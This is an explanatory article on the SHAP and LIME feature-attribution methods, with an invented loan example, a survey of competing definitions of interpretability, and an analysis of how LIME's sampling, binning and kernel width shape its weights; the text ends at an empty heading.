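# Limits of SHAP and LIME: what feature attributions show, why they disagree, and what "interpretable" means

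## Explaining single predictions of a black-box model

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) are methods for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning model. Each takes one prediction, such as a bank's estimate of the chance that an applicant will repay a loan, and returns a score for each feature, or input, behind it. A positive score means that the feature counts towards a higher prediction, and a negative score means that it counts towards a lower one. The list of scores is called a feature attribution, or attribution for short. Both methods belong to the field of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI).

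A model here is a function f that a computer has fitted to past examples. It turns an input x into a prediction f(x), such as a probability, a price or a category. The variables that make up the input are the model's features, such as income, debt and age for a loan, or the presence of each word for a spam filter. With some models, a person can see directly how the features lead to the prediction. A scorecard that adds ten points for a steady job and subtracts five for a missed payment needs no separate explanation. Lundberg and Lee (2017) wrote in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

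This is not possible with larger models. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, 32% of the reported AI applications used gradient boosting, a technique that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Nobody can follow hundreds of trees at once. In other cases, people cannot see inside the model. A third of the applications in the survey came from outside suppliers, and 46% of the firms using or planning to use AI said they only partly understood the technology, largely for that reason. A model is called a black-box model in both situations, whether a person cannot follow its workings or is not allowed to see them.

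An organisation that wants explanations can avoid black boxes by choosing an interpretable model, one whose workings a person can follow (writers dispute the term, and many use it more loosely). *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, a guide for medical researchers, gives logistic regression and decision trees as examples. The organisation can instead keep the black box and use a separate method, such as SHAP or LIME, to explain its predictions after training. These explanations are called post hoc.

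They are also model-agnostic, which means they work with any model that accepts inputs and returns outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, wanted this property so that the method would still work on future classifiers and users could compare quite different models through the same kind of explanation. But SHAP also has faster versions that use a model's internal structure. *XAI-Arena* (2026), a study of whether language models can judge the quality of explanations, used one SHAP program for linear models, another for tree-based models, and a generic one for neural networks.

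A method that treats the model as a black box relies on perturbations, which are altered copies of the input, and runs the model on them to see how the prediction changes. A perturbed text may lack some of the words, and a perturbed photograph may have some patches greyed out. LIME uses the results to fit a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black box near the input in question, and reports the surrogate's weights. SHAP averages the changes in the prediction as the features' values become known one after another. It measures each feature's contribution from a baseline, the model's average prediction, which is what one would predict without knowing any of the values. Some other attribution methods start from a reference input instead, such as a set of typical, uninformative values that the user picks.

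These explanations are local, meaning that they concern one prediction, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over all inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that a feature may matter greatly to a model overall but hardly at all near a given input, or the reverse. SHAP scores can still be combined into a global summary. *Explainable artificial intelligence in pancreatic cancer prediction* describes a common method, which is to average the absolute values of each feature's scores over many patients. The result ranks the features for the whole group but does not explain any individual prediction.

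### A loan applicant

The following example and all its figures are invented. A bank's model predicts the chance that an applicant will repay a loan. Its average prediction over past applicants is 0.60. For one applicant, who is 52, earns 24,000 a year and owes 14,000, the prediction is 0.35, and the bank turns her down. An analyst runs SHAP and LIME on this prediction and gets a list of feature attributions from each.

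| Feature | SHAP score | LIME condition | LIME weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | −0.20 | debt above 10,000 | −0.12 |
| Income | −0.10 | income of 30,000 or less | −0.09 |
| Age | +0.05 | age above 45 | +0.01 |

The SHAP scores add up to −0.25, exactly the difference between this applicant's prediction and the average. SHAP scores have this property by construction, and Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy. One can read the scores as steps from the average prediction to the applicant's, with debt lowering it from 0.60 to 0.40, income lowering it to 0.30, and age raising it to 0.35. SHAP software often draws these steps as a waterfall plot.

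Each weight in the LIME list belongs to a condition, such as "debt above 10,000". The software cuts each numerical feature into ranges and reports a weight for the range the applicant falls into, so the same condition would appear for someone who owes 11,000 and someone who owes 90,000. These weights add up to −0.20. They need not add up to −0.25 or any other meaningful figure because, as Lundberg and Lee showed, LIME's usual settings do not guarantee local accuracy.

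SHAP and LIME outputs can look much alike on screen. In the original illustration of LIME, a model predicts that a patient has flu. Sneezing and headache appear in green as evidence for the prediction, and the absence of fatigue appears in red as evidence against it. For tabular data, *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a LIME display that shows the predicted probability of each class, a bar for each feature's weight, and the person's actual values. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Credit Risk Assessment using Machine Learning*, a 2025 lending study, attaches similar LIME plots to decisions about individual applicants. The colours follow no fixed convention. *XAI-Arena* redrew LIME's plots to match SHAP's, with red for positive scores and blue for negative ones, whereas red marks evidence against the prediction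 in the flu illustration.

The signs also need careful reading, because they depend on which outcome the program explains. Many programs explain the class that the model predicts. If the bank's software treats any repayment chance below one half as a predicted default, it may explain this applicant's 0.65 chance of default against an average of 0.40. Debt then scores +0.20, income +0.10 and age −0.05. Explaining the chance of repayment instead, for the same model and applicant, would reverse all three signs.

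### Where the two methods came from

SHAP builds on an older idea from economics. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, traces it to 1953, when the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to assess what each player can expect from a game in which players gain by forming coalitions. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, later described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". When the idea is applied to a model, the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. Several researchers had applied it this way before SHAP existed.

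Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in 2016, without using game theory, to address the problem of trust. A doctor who gets only a prediction has no grounds for acting on it, and a developer who knows only a model's test accuracy may misjudge how well it will work in use. They promised a method that would explain any classifier's predictions in terms a person could understand, with explanations that were faithful to what the model does. They wrote that only a complete description of a model can be completely faithful to it, so they aimed for faithfulness in the neighbourhood of one input.

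LIME's best-known demonstration used a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of the test messages right. For one message, LIME gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection that would not help it classify messages from elsewhere, and this could not be seen from its accuracy.

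In 2017, Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods, including LIME, all explain a prediction by adding up one score per feature. They listed three conditions that such scores should meet, including local accuracy and consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes more, or no less, regardless of the other features, its score must not fall. Given a fixed way of treating features as absent, only the scores from Shapley's formula meet all three conditions. Lundberg and Lee considered LIME's settings rules of thumb that needed correcting, and showed that weighting the perturbed copies differently makes LIME's own fitting procedure return Shapley values. LIME and SHAP are therefore more closely related than their separate origins suggest, and their scores differ because of choices that users seldom see.

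### How widely people use them

*From XAI to Stories* (2026) calls SHAP and LIME the two most widely adopted post hoc techniques, citing a 2020 source. Many papers open with similar statements, but counts of actual use show SHAP well ahead of LIME in most places.

In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 81% of the firms that used AI applied some explanation method. The most common were general rankings of feature importance (72%) and Shapley-based explanations (64%). *Rule of Thumb* (2026) looked for research papers that used explanation methods to form new scientific hypotheses and found 56, of which 39 used SHAP. That share is probably somewhat high, because "SHAP" was one of the search terms. Among the health studies in *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, 22 used a dedicated explanation method, 21 of them SHAP and one LIME, with a marked rise in 2025.

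LIME is relatively more popular among people who work with text. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 specialists, of whom eight mentioned SHAP-based methods and seven mentioned LIME. The sample is tiny, but the result fits LIME's origins in text classification. In some fields, neither method dominates. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* found 61 studies with some form of explanation, of which 45 used plain feature-importance rankings, nine used SHAP and one used LIME.

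Such figures overstate how often anyone explains a single prediction. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care*, a review of models that predict outcomes for intensive-care patients with sepsis, found that SHAP was the most common explanation method in that field, but that researchers mostly used it to rank features across all patients. Few studies connected an explanation to a treatment decision or to what clinicians did. Explaining the rejected loan applicant's own case is closer to what both methods were designed to do than much of their published use is.

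### What the applicant would want to know

If the bank gives her the SHAP list, she would naturally read "debt −0.20" to mean that without the debt her chance would have been 0.55. Whether that is right depends on what the score measures, especially what the method substituted for her debt when it treated the debt as unknown. The LIME weight of −0.12 is similarly hard to interpret because it comes from a surrogate model and applies to a range of debts.

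If she gets both lists, she will also want to know whether they contradict each other. Debt comes first in both, but its value is −0.20 in one and −0.12 in the other, and the two numbers may not measure the same thing. This problem is common, since over half the firms in the Bank of England survey used three or more explanation methods.

Neither list establishes that the bank's model counts debt against applicants in general, or that age barely affects its predictions. Nor does either show that debt makes people default, since the scores describe one model's output and another model may produce different ones. Salih and colleagues trained four models on the same ten variables to identify people who had had a heart attack, then ran LIME on all four for the same person. This person's alcohol consumption counted towards a heart attack in two of the models and against it in the other two. Someone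 shown only one of those lists could not have known that other models disagreed. How much can the applicant infer from her list about how the bank's model would treat a different applicant, or would treat her next year with half the debt?

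## What interpretable, explainable and intelligible are taken to mean

Researchers apply the words "interpretable", "explainable" and "intelligible" to models, explanations and whole systems, and they disagree about what each word requires. The bank in the loan example could tell its regulator that its lending model is interpretable or explainable, or that its decisions are intelligible, because every decision now comes with a SHAP list. The claim that the model is interpretable is true under some published definitions and false under others.

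Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, published the same year as LIME, observed that many papers called models interpretable without defining the term. Their reasons for wanting interpretability, such as trust, fairness or causal insight, often had little to do with each other. Lipton concluded that the word covers several separate ideas and sorted them into two families, transparency and post hoc interpretability. A model is transparent if a person can understand how it works. It has post hoc interpretability if a person can get useful information about it that need not show how it works, such as a written justification, a picture, a similar past case, or a local surrogate of the kind LIME fits. People's explanations of their own decisions are also post hoc, because others can't inspect how their brains work.

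### Following the model's own workings

Lipton divided transparency further, according to what the person understands. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in a reasonable time. This depends more on the model's size than its type. Lipton therefore denied that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are interpretable by nature, since a compact neural network can be easier to work through than a very deep tree. Size can refer to the whole model or to the calculation for a single prediction. A balanced tree with 4,096 leaves is too big to take in at once, but each prediction takes only twelve yes-or-no questions.

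Decomposability means that every input, parameter and calculation in the model has an intuitive meaning. One node of a medical decision tree might stand for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. A model built on anonymous or heavily processed features is not decomposable, however small it is. Lipton also warned that a part with an obvious meaning can still mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity.

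Algorithmic transparency concerns training. For a linear model, one can prove that training will reach a unique solution, but Lipton saw no way to guarantee in advance that training a deep network would work on a new problem. Such a guarantee helps a developer who has to retrain a model every month, but not a rejected applicant.

Lipton linked decomposability to the word "intelligible", which Lou, Caruana and Gehrke had used in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012). They had in mind generalised additive models, which give each feature its own curve and add up the results:

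f(x) = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

For a classifier, a fixed function then turns the sum into a probability. A plot of f₁ shows what the first feature contributes at each of its values. The curves can bend, so the model can fit patterns that a straight line would miss, but no feature's contribution depends on the value of another. A 2013 follow-up relaxed this restriction by adding terms for selected pairs of features.

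In 2015 Caruana and colleagues wrote about intelligible models for hospital data. Lipton retells one of their cases, in which a model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive. In an additive model, a doctor can find this problem by looking at the term for asthma.

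### Rudin's line between interpretable models and explained black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguished interpretable models from explanations, which much of the field had treated as the same thing. An interpretable model is usually one whose designers have constrained its form so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the subject. They might limit it to a handful of features, or force the predicted risk of default to rise with the number of missed payments. An explanation, as most researchers used the word, was a second model that copied most of a black box's behaviour.

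Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, put the idea into a formula for training. The designer looks for the model f that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C · InterpretabilityPenalty(f), subject to InterpretabilityConstraint(f)

The loss measures the model's errors on the n training examples zᵢ. The penalty grows with whatever makes the model hard to follow, such as the number of features it uses, and C sets how much accuracy the designer would give up for simplicity. The constraint rules out some models altogether. The penalty and the constraint both act during fitting, so no method applied afterwards can make f interpretable in this sense.

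The right penalty depends on the domain. Using few features helps with a table of patient records, but an image classifier that looked at only a few pixels would be no easier to understand. For this reason, Rudin held that there can be no all-purpose definition of interpretability. Rudin also described a spectrum that runs from models whose variables a person can grasp jointly to models with one light constraint, such as a requirement that the prediction increase with one variable. An ensemble of a thousand trees with that single constraint would be on the spectrum, although nobody could follow it.

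Rudin also wanted to stop using the word "explanation" for approximations of a black box. Suppose a model uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Because both features are correlated with race in the data, a surrogate that does use race may match the predictions well. Its "explanation" would then be that the model predicted someone's arrest because they are black, even though the model did not use race. Rudin believed that the news organisation ProPublica had made roughly this mistake in its analysis of COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. "Summaries of predictions" or "trends" would be less misleading names for what such methods produce.

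### Definitions that depend on the reader

Other writers define interpretability in terms of human understanding. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives the most quoted definition, the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". Miller defined it as the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision. Neither definition specifies whether the person must understand the model itself or only an account of it.

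Doshi-Velez and Kim were more exact about how to test for interpretability. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, describe the three levels of testing that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed. At the most demanding level, specialists such as doctors use the explanations in their real work. Below that, lay people do a simplified version of the task. At the lowest level, the tests involve no people and rely on a stand-in measure, such as the length of the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought these stand-ins worked best after studies with people had shown that a type of model was interpretable.

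*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), a survey of about 400 works, defines an AI system as explainable to a given audience if it produces details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy for that audience to understand. A chart might therefore make a model explainable to a data scientist but not to a loan applicant. The survey treats interpretability as passive, meaning the level at which a model makes sense to an observer, and explainability as active, meaning anything a model does to clarify its workings.

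This wording fits SHAP and LIME badly because the details are supposed to come from the model, but a separate program produces a SHAP list. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues still count both methods as explainability techniques. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) raises a similar difficulty by defining an explainable system as one that is self-explanatory. This definition covers SHAP only if "system" means the model and the SHAP software together.

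Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, judged an explanation by its interpretability, meaning that it describes the system in terms simple enough for the user, and its completeness, meaning that it describes the system accurately. A more complete explanation lets someone predict the system's behaviour in more situations. The two aims can conflict. A full list of a network's parameters and operations is perfectly complete but too long to understand, since one popular image classifier has around 50 million parameters and carries out about 10 billion operations per picture. Gilpin and colleagues thought interpretability alone was not enough and reserved the word "explainability" for systems that could also defend their actions, answer relevant questions and withstand an audit.

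Standards bodies also define these terms, and their definitions differ. ISO/IEC 22989, an international vocabulary standard for AI published in 2022, defines explainability as the property of an AI system to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. This nearly describes a feature attribution. The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists "explainable and interpretable" as a single characteristic of trustworthy AI but defines each word separately. Explainability refers to a representation of the mechanisms by which the system operates, and interpretability refers to the meaning of its output given the system's purpose. A SHAP list could meet the ISO definition of explainability but not NIST's, because it gives factors, not a mechanism.

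### Where the definitions contradict each other

Some of these differences are only in emphasis, but others are logical conflicts. The conflicts are clear if we treat "interpretable models" and "explainable models" as two sets and ask how they overlap.

- Nauta and colleagues treat the sets as identical. They do so on purpose, so that their survey would not leave out work because of its vocabulary.
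- Gilpin and colleagues place the explainable models inside the interpretable ones. In their words, explainable models are "interpretable by default", but the reverse does not always hold.
- Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, an attempt to describe all explanation methods in one framework, identifies a line of work that nests them the other way round. If a model's workings are transparent, it can explain its outputs, so every interpretable model is explainable.
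- *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) keeps the sets apart. An interpretable model provides understandable interpretations of its own predictions, while calling a model "explainable" implies that it is still a black box and that post hoc techniques might make its predictions understandable.

No two of these claims can both be right unless one of the sets is empty or the sets coincide. The conflict is clearest for a deep network with a good post hoc explanation. If such a network is explainable, it must be interpretable according to Gilpin and colleagues, but it cannot be interpretable according to *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*.

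Barredo Arrieta and colleagues instead treat explainability as the broader concept, because one can explain a model that was never designed to be interpretable. But in the same survey they define interpretability as the ability to explain or provide meaning in understandable terms, which is hard to distinguish from explainability. They also equate intelligibility with understanding what a model does without any explanation of its internal structure, and a few pages later with decomposability, which concerns that structure.

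Some writers swap the meanings of the two words. *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (Haji Mohammadkhani, Bommi and colleagues, 2023) uses "interpretability" for the relation between a model's inputs and outputs, and "explainability" for its internal logic. NIST's definitions are broadly similar. Rudin roughly reverses them, using "interpretable" to describe the model's own reasoning and "explanation" for an outside account of its outputs.

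Because researchers define these terms differently, they also disagree about which models the terms describe. Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues list random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, among the inherently interpretable models. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues find that combining trees removes every kind of transparency a single tree has. *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (2024) defines interpretability as a person's ability to follow a model's decision-making without external aids, and gives random forests as an example of models that are hard to follow.

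Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also changed Lipton's categories by nesting them, so that every simulatable model is decomposable and every decomposable model is algorithmically transparent. Lipton did not nest them, and the original definitions do not imply the nesting. Consider a tree with two questions about anonymous features, such as whether "V17" is above 0.3. A person can easily work out its predictions by hand, which makes it simulatable, but it is not decomposable because its parts have no meaning to anyone.

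### How the LIME paper uses the words

In their 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues apply "interpretable" to at least four things. The first is an explanation, which must give a qualitative understanding of how the inputs relate to the output. The second is a representation of the data. A text classifier may work on word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that stand for words, while the explanation refers to the presence or absence of ordinary words. This simpler encoding is the "interpretable representation". The third is the surrogate, which they call an "interpretable model". The fourth is the black box itself, as when they write that many of the best classifiers "are not currently interpretable". They also ask for explanations that are faithful and "intelligible", apparently meaning the same as interpretable.

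"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, calls linear models, decision trees and rule lists only "potentially interpretable", because an individual tree or list may be too complicated. It measures that complexity separately, by the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. According to the paper, a linear or additive model "may or may not be interpretable", since no user can be expected to understand a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute. The paper also treats interpretability as dependent on the audience. A machine-learning specialist may be able to read a small Bayesian network (a diagram of which variables depend on which), where a lay person would prefer a few weighted features.

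Ribeiro and colleagues did not claim that running LIME makes a black box interpretable, but shortened versions of their claims can suggest it. In the sentence "LIME explains a prediction by learning an interpretable model", the interpretable model is the surrogate, not the classifier. In LIME's full name, Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, "interpretable" describes the explanations.

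### Four models to test the definitions on

The table applies each definition, as worded, to four invented models. The first is a spam filter that adds up weights for 20,000 words. The second is a lending model, a decision tree that applies at most three tests, on debt, income and missed payments. The third is an additive lending model with ten features and a plotted curve for each. The fourth is a deep neural network for lending, with a SHAP chart for each prediction.

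| Definition | Linear model, 20,000 features | Shallow tree | Additive model with curves | Deep network with SHAP chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatable (Lipton) | No | Yes | Just about | No |
| Decomposable (Lipton), or intelligible (Lou, Caruana and Gehrke) | Yes, word by word | Yes | Yes | No |
| Algorithmically transparent (Lipton) | Yes | Depends on the training method | Depends on the training method | No |
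| Interpretable (Doshi-Velez and Kim) | Doubtful | Yes | Probably | Possibly, if readers understand the chart |
| Interpretable (Rudin) | Usually not | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explainable (Barredo Arrieta and colleagues) | To specialists | To almost anyone | To people who can read a graph | To people who find the chart clear |
| Interpretable and complete (Gilpin and colleagues) | Complete only | Both | Both | The chart is interpretable but far from complete |
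| Interpretable or explainable (*Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*) | Unclear | Interpretable | Interpretable | Explainable only |
| Explainable (ISO/IEC 22989) | Yes, if it reports the main words | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the chart has the right factors |
| Explainable (NIST) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |

The shallow tree satisfies nearly every definition, which may be why so many authors use it as their example, but it can't help anyone choose between the definitions. The additive model also does well, although reading ten curves and adding the results by hand is tedious, and with a hundred features the model would no longer be simulatable.

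Although the spam filter is simple, it meets some of the definitions and not others. Its whole description fits in one sentence and every weight belongs to a familiar word, but nobody can hold 20,000 weights in mind. For a short message with forty different words, a person could look up the forty weights and add them, so the filter is simulatable for that one prediction but not as a whole. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues class linear regression as a transparent model that needs no post hoc analysis, but add that it must be small to stay simulatable and that lay audiences may need visual aids anyway. By the standard of Ribeiro and colleagues, it could make sense to run LIME on this filter to pick out the handful of words that mattered most, even though all its weights are visible.

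Whether the deep network qualifies depends on the definition. Definitions about the model's own workings exclude it, with or without the SHAP chart. Definitions about what a person receives may include it if the chart is clear and, for some of them, correct. Of these, Gilpin and colleagues' test of completeness is the most demanding. A chart for one applicant does little to help the loan officer anticipate the network's decision about the next one, while a copy of the tree would let the officer anticipate all of the tree's decisions.

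### Whether a definition is worth having

Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023) describe two camps in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, a manifesto of open problems in the field. One considers attempts to define these terms futile, unnecessary or even harmful, and the other keeps proposing definitions.

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Krishnan argues that "interpretability" and related terms have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. Krishnan also argues that interpretability is only a means to other ends, such as decisions that are justified or free of discrimination, and that people can often pursue those ends directly. For example, an auditor who suspects a lending model of discrimination can compare its decisions and error rates across groups of applicants without understanding how it works inside. On this view, a long search for the right definition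 distracts from the problems that made people ask for interpretability.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher disagreed in *What is Interpretability?* (2021), arguing that neural networks are explainable in the same ways as any other scientific phenomenon, and that a complex explanation is still an explanation, though harder to understand. For them, a person interprets an explanation by producing another from it that is easier to understand. Writing out a network's full calculation explains its output, and replacing that calculation with a short approximate rule interprets the explanation. Practically every model is explainable in this sense, so the term would be of little help to a regulator who wanted to tell one model from another.

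Saeed and Omlin (2021) reviewed 58 papers on the field's open problems in *Explainable AI (XAI)*. They report that without a satisfactory definition, nobody can determine whether a new method explains models better than an old one. After setting out three conflicting distinctions from other papers, they added a fourth. In theirs, explainability provides insights to an audience that needs them, and interpretability is the degree to which those insights make sense given what the audience knows. Longo and colleagues thought it risky to add new usages to a confused field and advised comparing the existing ones first. They hoped for a settled vocabulary, but suggested that authors should at least say what they mean each time.

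These terms have no settled definitions. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, distinguishes "interpretable" from "explainable" but then uses them interchangeably, as is common in the literature. It describes their rough meaning as undisputed, which is hard to reconcile with surveys that give them opposite meanings. In October 2026, Zhong still found three incompatible positions on how the words are related. Neither work counted how often each usage occurs, so it is unclear whether any of them is becoming standard.

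The sceptics seem to be right that no single definition will serve every purpose, and even Rudin, who relies heavily on the word "interpretable", agrees. But authors still need to define the term. Lipton asks anyone who claims that a model is interpretable to fix one meaning, and then to show that the model has the property or, for a post hoc method, to name an objective and give evidence that the method achieves it. Krishnan's argument also suggests naming the objective, since doing so may reveal that some other check would meet it better.

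### "SHAP makes the model interpretable"

Taken literally, this sentence describes a change in the model, but SHAP does not change the trained function f. A black-box model therefore remains a black box after the analysis under Rudin's definition or any of Lipton's forms of transparency.

Zhong's framework allows more charitable readings because it separately defines the interpretability of a model, post hoc interpretability and the interpretability of an explanation. Post hoc interpretability is the capacity to learn something about a trained model with an additional method. The sentence is true in that sense, but nearly any method would make it true, including one that yielded a single trivial fact. The interpretability of an explanation is the degree to which its recipient understands it. Only a study with people can show whether loan applicants understand a SHAP chart. Such studies are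 fairly rare. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method, and found that about one in five tested it with users, while one in three evaluated it only with selected examples.

People can understand and believe a wrong explanation, so even a successful user study would not show that the chart matches what the model does. Nauta and colleagues therefore distinguish convincing explanations from correct ones. Lipton warned that a method tuned to satisfy its audience may produce plausible falsehoods.

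The ambiguity does most damage when someone proves that a model is "interpretable" in one sense and relies on the claim in another. Suppose a bank allows only interpretable models in lending, because its auditors must be able to work out how a model would treat any applicant. A supplier offers a deep network with SHAP charts and a study in which loan officers found the charts easy to read. The study shows that the charts are interpretable, but the policy applies to the network, and the charts do not enable auditors to work out how it would treat any applicant. If the bank accepts the study as proof that the network meets its policy, it will have a model that its auditors cannot check, even though nobody lied.

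The supplier could prevent this by replacing the adjective with a full claim about who learns what from the chart. For example, it could claim that a loan officer who reads the chart can name the features that moved this applicant's prediction furthest from the average. That claim is narrow enough to check. A claim that the officer can also tell what the network would have predicted with half the debt is much stronger, and whether it holds depends on what the numbers in the chart measure.

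## What a LIME weight measures

A LIME weight is a coefficient in the linear surrogate that the program fits to altered copies of one input. It depends on the black box, but also on how the program alters the copies, how many it makes and how much each one counts. Two analysts who explain the same prediction with different settings can get weights with opposite signs for the same feature.

### From one input to a list of weights

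To explain how a hypothetical spam filter classifies the message "Claim your free prize now", LIME first represents the message as a row of ones and zeros, where 1 means that a word is present and 0 means that it is absent. The full message is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). For a photograph, each number represents a super-pixel, a patch of similar neighbouring pixels, and 0 means that the patch is greyed out.

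The program then makes the altered copies. For text, it picks at random how many of the distinct words to delete, then which ones, and removes every occurrence (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*). One copy might be "Claim free now", written as (1, 0, 1, 0, 1). The filter returns a spam probability for each copy. The LIME package's documentation gives a default of 5,000 copies, so a single explanation takes 5,000 runs of the model. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds for this with a forest of 1,000 trees on a laptop, but around ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network.

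Copies that resemble the original count for more. The original paper gives each copy z of the input x the weight

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is a measure of distance and σ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly a copy's influence fades with distance. For text, D depends only on the share of distinct words deleted. At the package's default width, "Claim free now" counts for about 0.67 of an unaltered copy, and a copy with one word left counts for about 0.09.

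The last step is to fit the surrogate g, which adds up one weight for each word that is present. LIME's explanation is the g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z′ is the row of ones and zeros for the copy z. The loss L measures how badly the surrogate imitates the black box, with nearby copies counting most. The penalty Ω measures the surrogate's complexity. In the original paper, it is zero if at most K weights are nonzero and infinite otherwise, so the user gets at most K words. Because trying every set of K words would take too long, Ribeiro and colleagues chose K words with the lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and then fitted their weights by ordinary least squares.

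The package does this differently by default. If the user asks for six features or fewer, it adds them to the surrogate one at a time. Otherwise it fits all the features at once and keeps those with the largest contributions. It also fits the final weights by ridge regression, which pulls them slightly towards zero.

### How the tabular version bins numbers

A debt can't be removed the way a word can, so the version of LIME for tables defines "off" differently. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe the default program in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. It divides each numerical feature into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data. These bins are the ranges shown in its output, such as "debt above 10,000". To make a copy, the program picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value within it. A feature is "on" if the copy's value falls in the same bin as the original's,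 and "off" otherwise.

The program draws each feature separately, so the copies don't preserve correlations between features in the data. It may well combine an age of 20 with a top-quarter income, even if the bank has never had such an applicant.

Garreau and von Luxburg also worked out the value that each weight approaches as the number of copies grows, assuming that the program keeps every feature and applies no ridge penalty. Their formula can look forbidding, but it rearranges into a simple difference:

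weight of a feature = average prediction for copies inside the bin − average prediction for copies outside it

In the invented loan example, LIME gave "debt above 10,000" a weight of −0.12. This means that copies with debts above 10,000 had predictions 0.12 lower, on average, than copies with smaller debts. The copies in both groups have varied incomes and ages, but both averages use the kernel weights, so copies that share the applicant's income and age bins count for more. The −0.12 does not measure how her own prediction would change if she paid off a particular part of her debt.

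Two applicants whose features all fall in the same bins therefore get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model gives them very different predictions. But debts of 9,900 and 10,100 fall on opposite sides of a bin boundary and may get quite different weights. Garreau and von Luxburg suggested that this could explain why other researchers had seen LIME's explanations change sharply between similar inputs.

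If users switch binning off, a weight is closer to an ordinary slope. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) shows that, with enough perturbed copies, the weights from one such version of LIME match those of SmoothGrad, a method that averages the model's gradient, or local steepness, over random points near the input. The weights then depend heavily on how far those points lie from the input.

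### A slope whose sign depends on the neighbourhood

Suppose that the model has one feature and computes f(x) = x³ − x, and that we want to explain its prediction at x = 0. Instead of using a kernel, we sample evenly between −a and a and fit the best straight line by least squares. The function is symmetric about the origin, so the line passes through zero and its slope is the average of x · f(x) divided by the average of x²:

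slope = (a⁴/5 − a²/3) / (a²/3) = 3a²/5 − 1

The table gives the slope for several neighbourhoods, along with R², the share of the variation in the model's predictions that the line accounts for.

| Neighbourhood | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.99 | 1.00 |
| −1 to 1 | −0.40 | 0.70 |
| −1.29 to 1.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| −2 to 2 | +1.40 | 0.64 |
| −4 to 4 | +8.60 | 0.81 |

With a = 1, the explanation is that raising x lowers the prediction, and with a = 2, that raising x increases it. At a width in between, x seems not to matter, although it is the model's only feature. Each line is the best one for its neighbourhood. They differ because the function falls near zero and rises steeply further out, and a single slope has to average over both. A LIME weight is therefore incomplete without its kernel width.

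The same thing happens with real models. Garreau and von Luxburg explained a wine-quality model at many kernel widths and found a feature whose weight changed sign as the width grew. Mardaoui and Garreau found that the word "came" in one document had a negative weight at a width of about 0.1 and a positive weight above 0.2. The default is 0.25 on their scale, and they knew of no principled way of choosing the width.

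### The default kernel width

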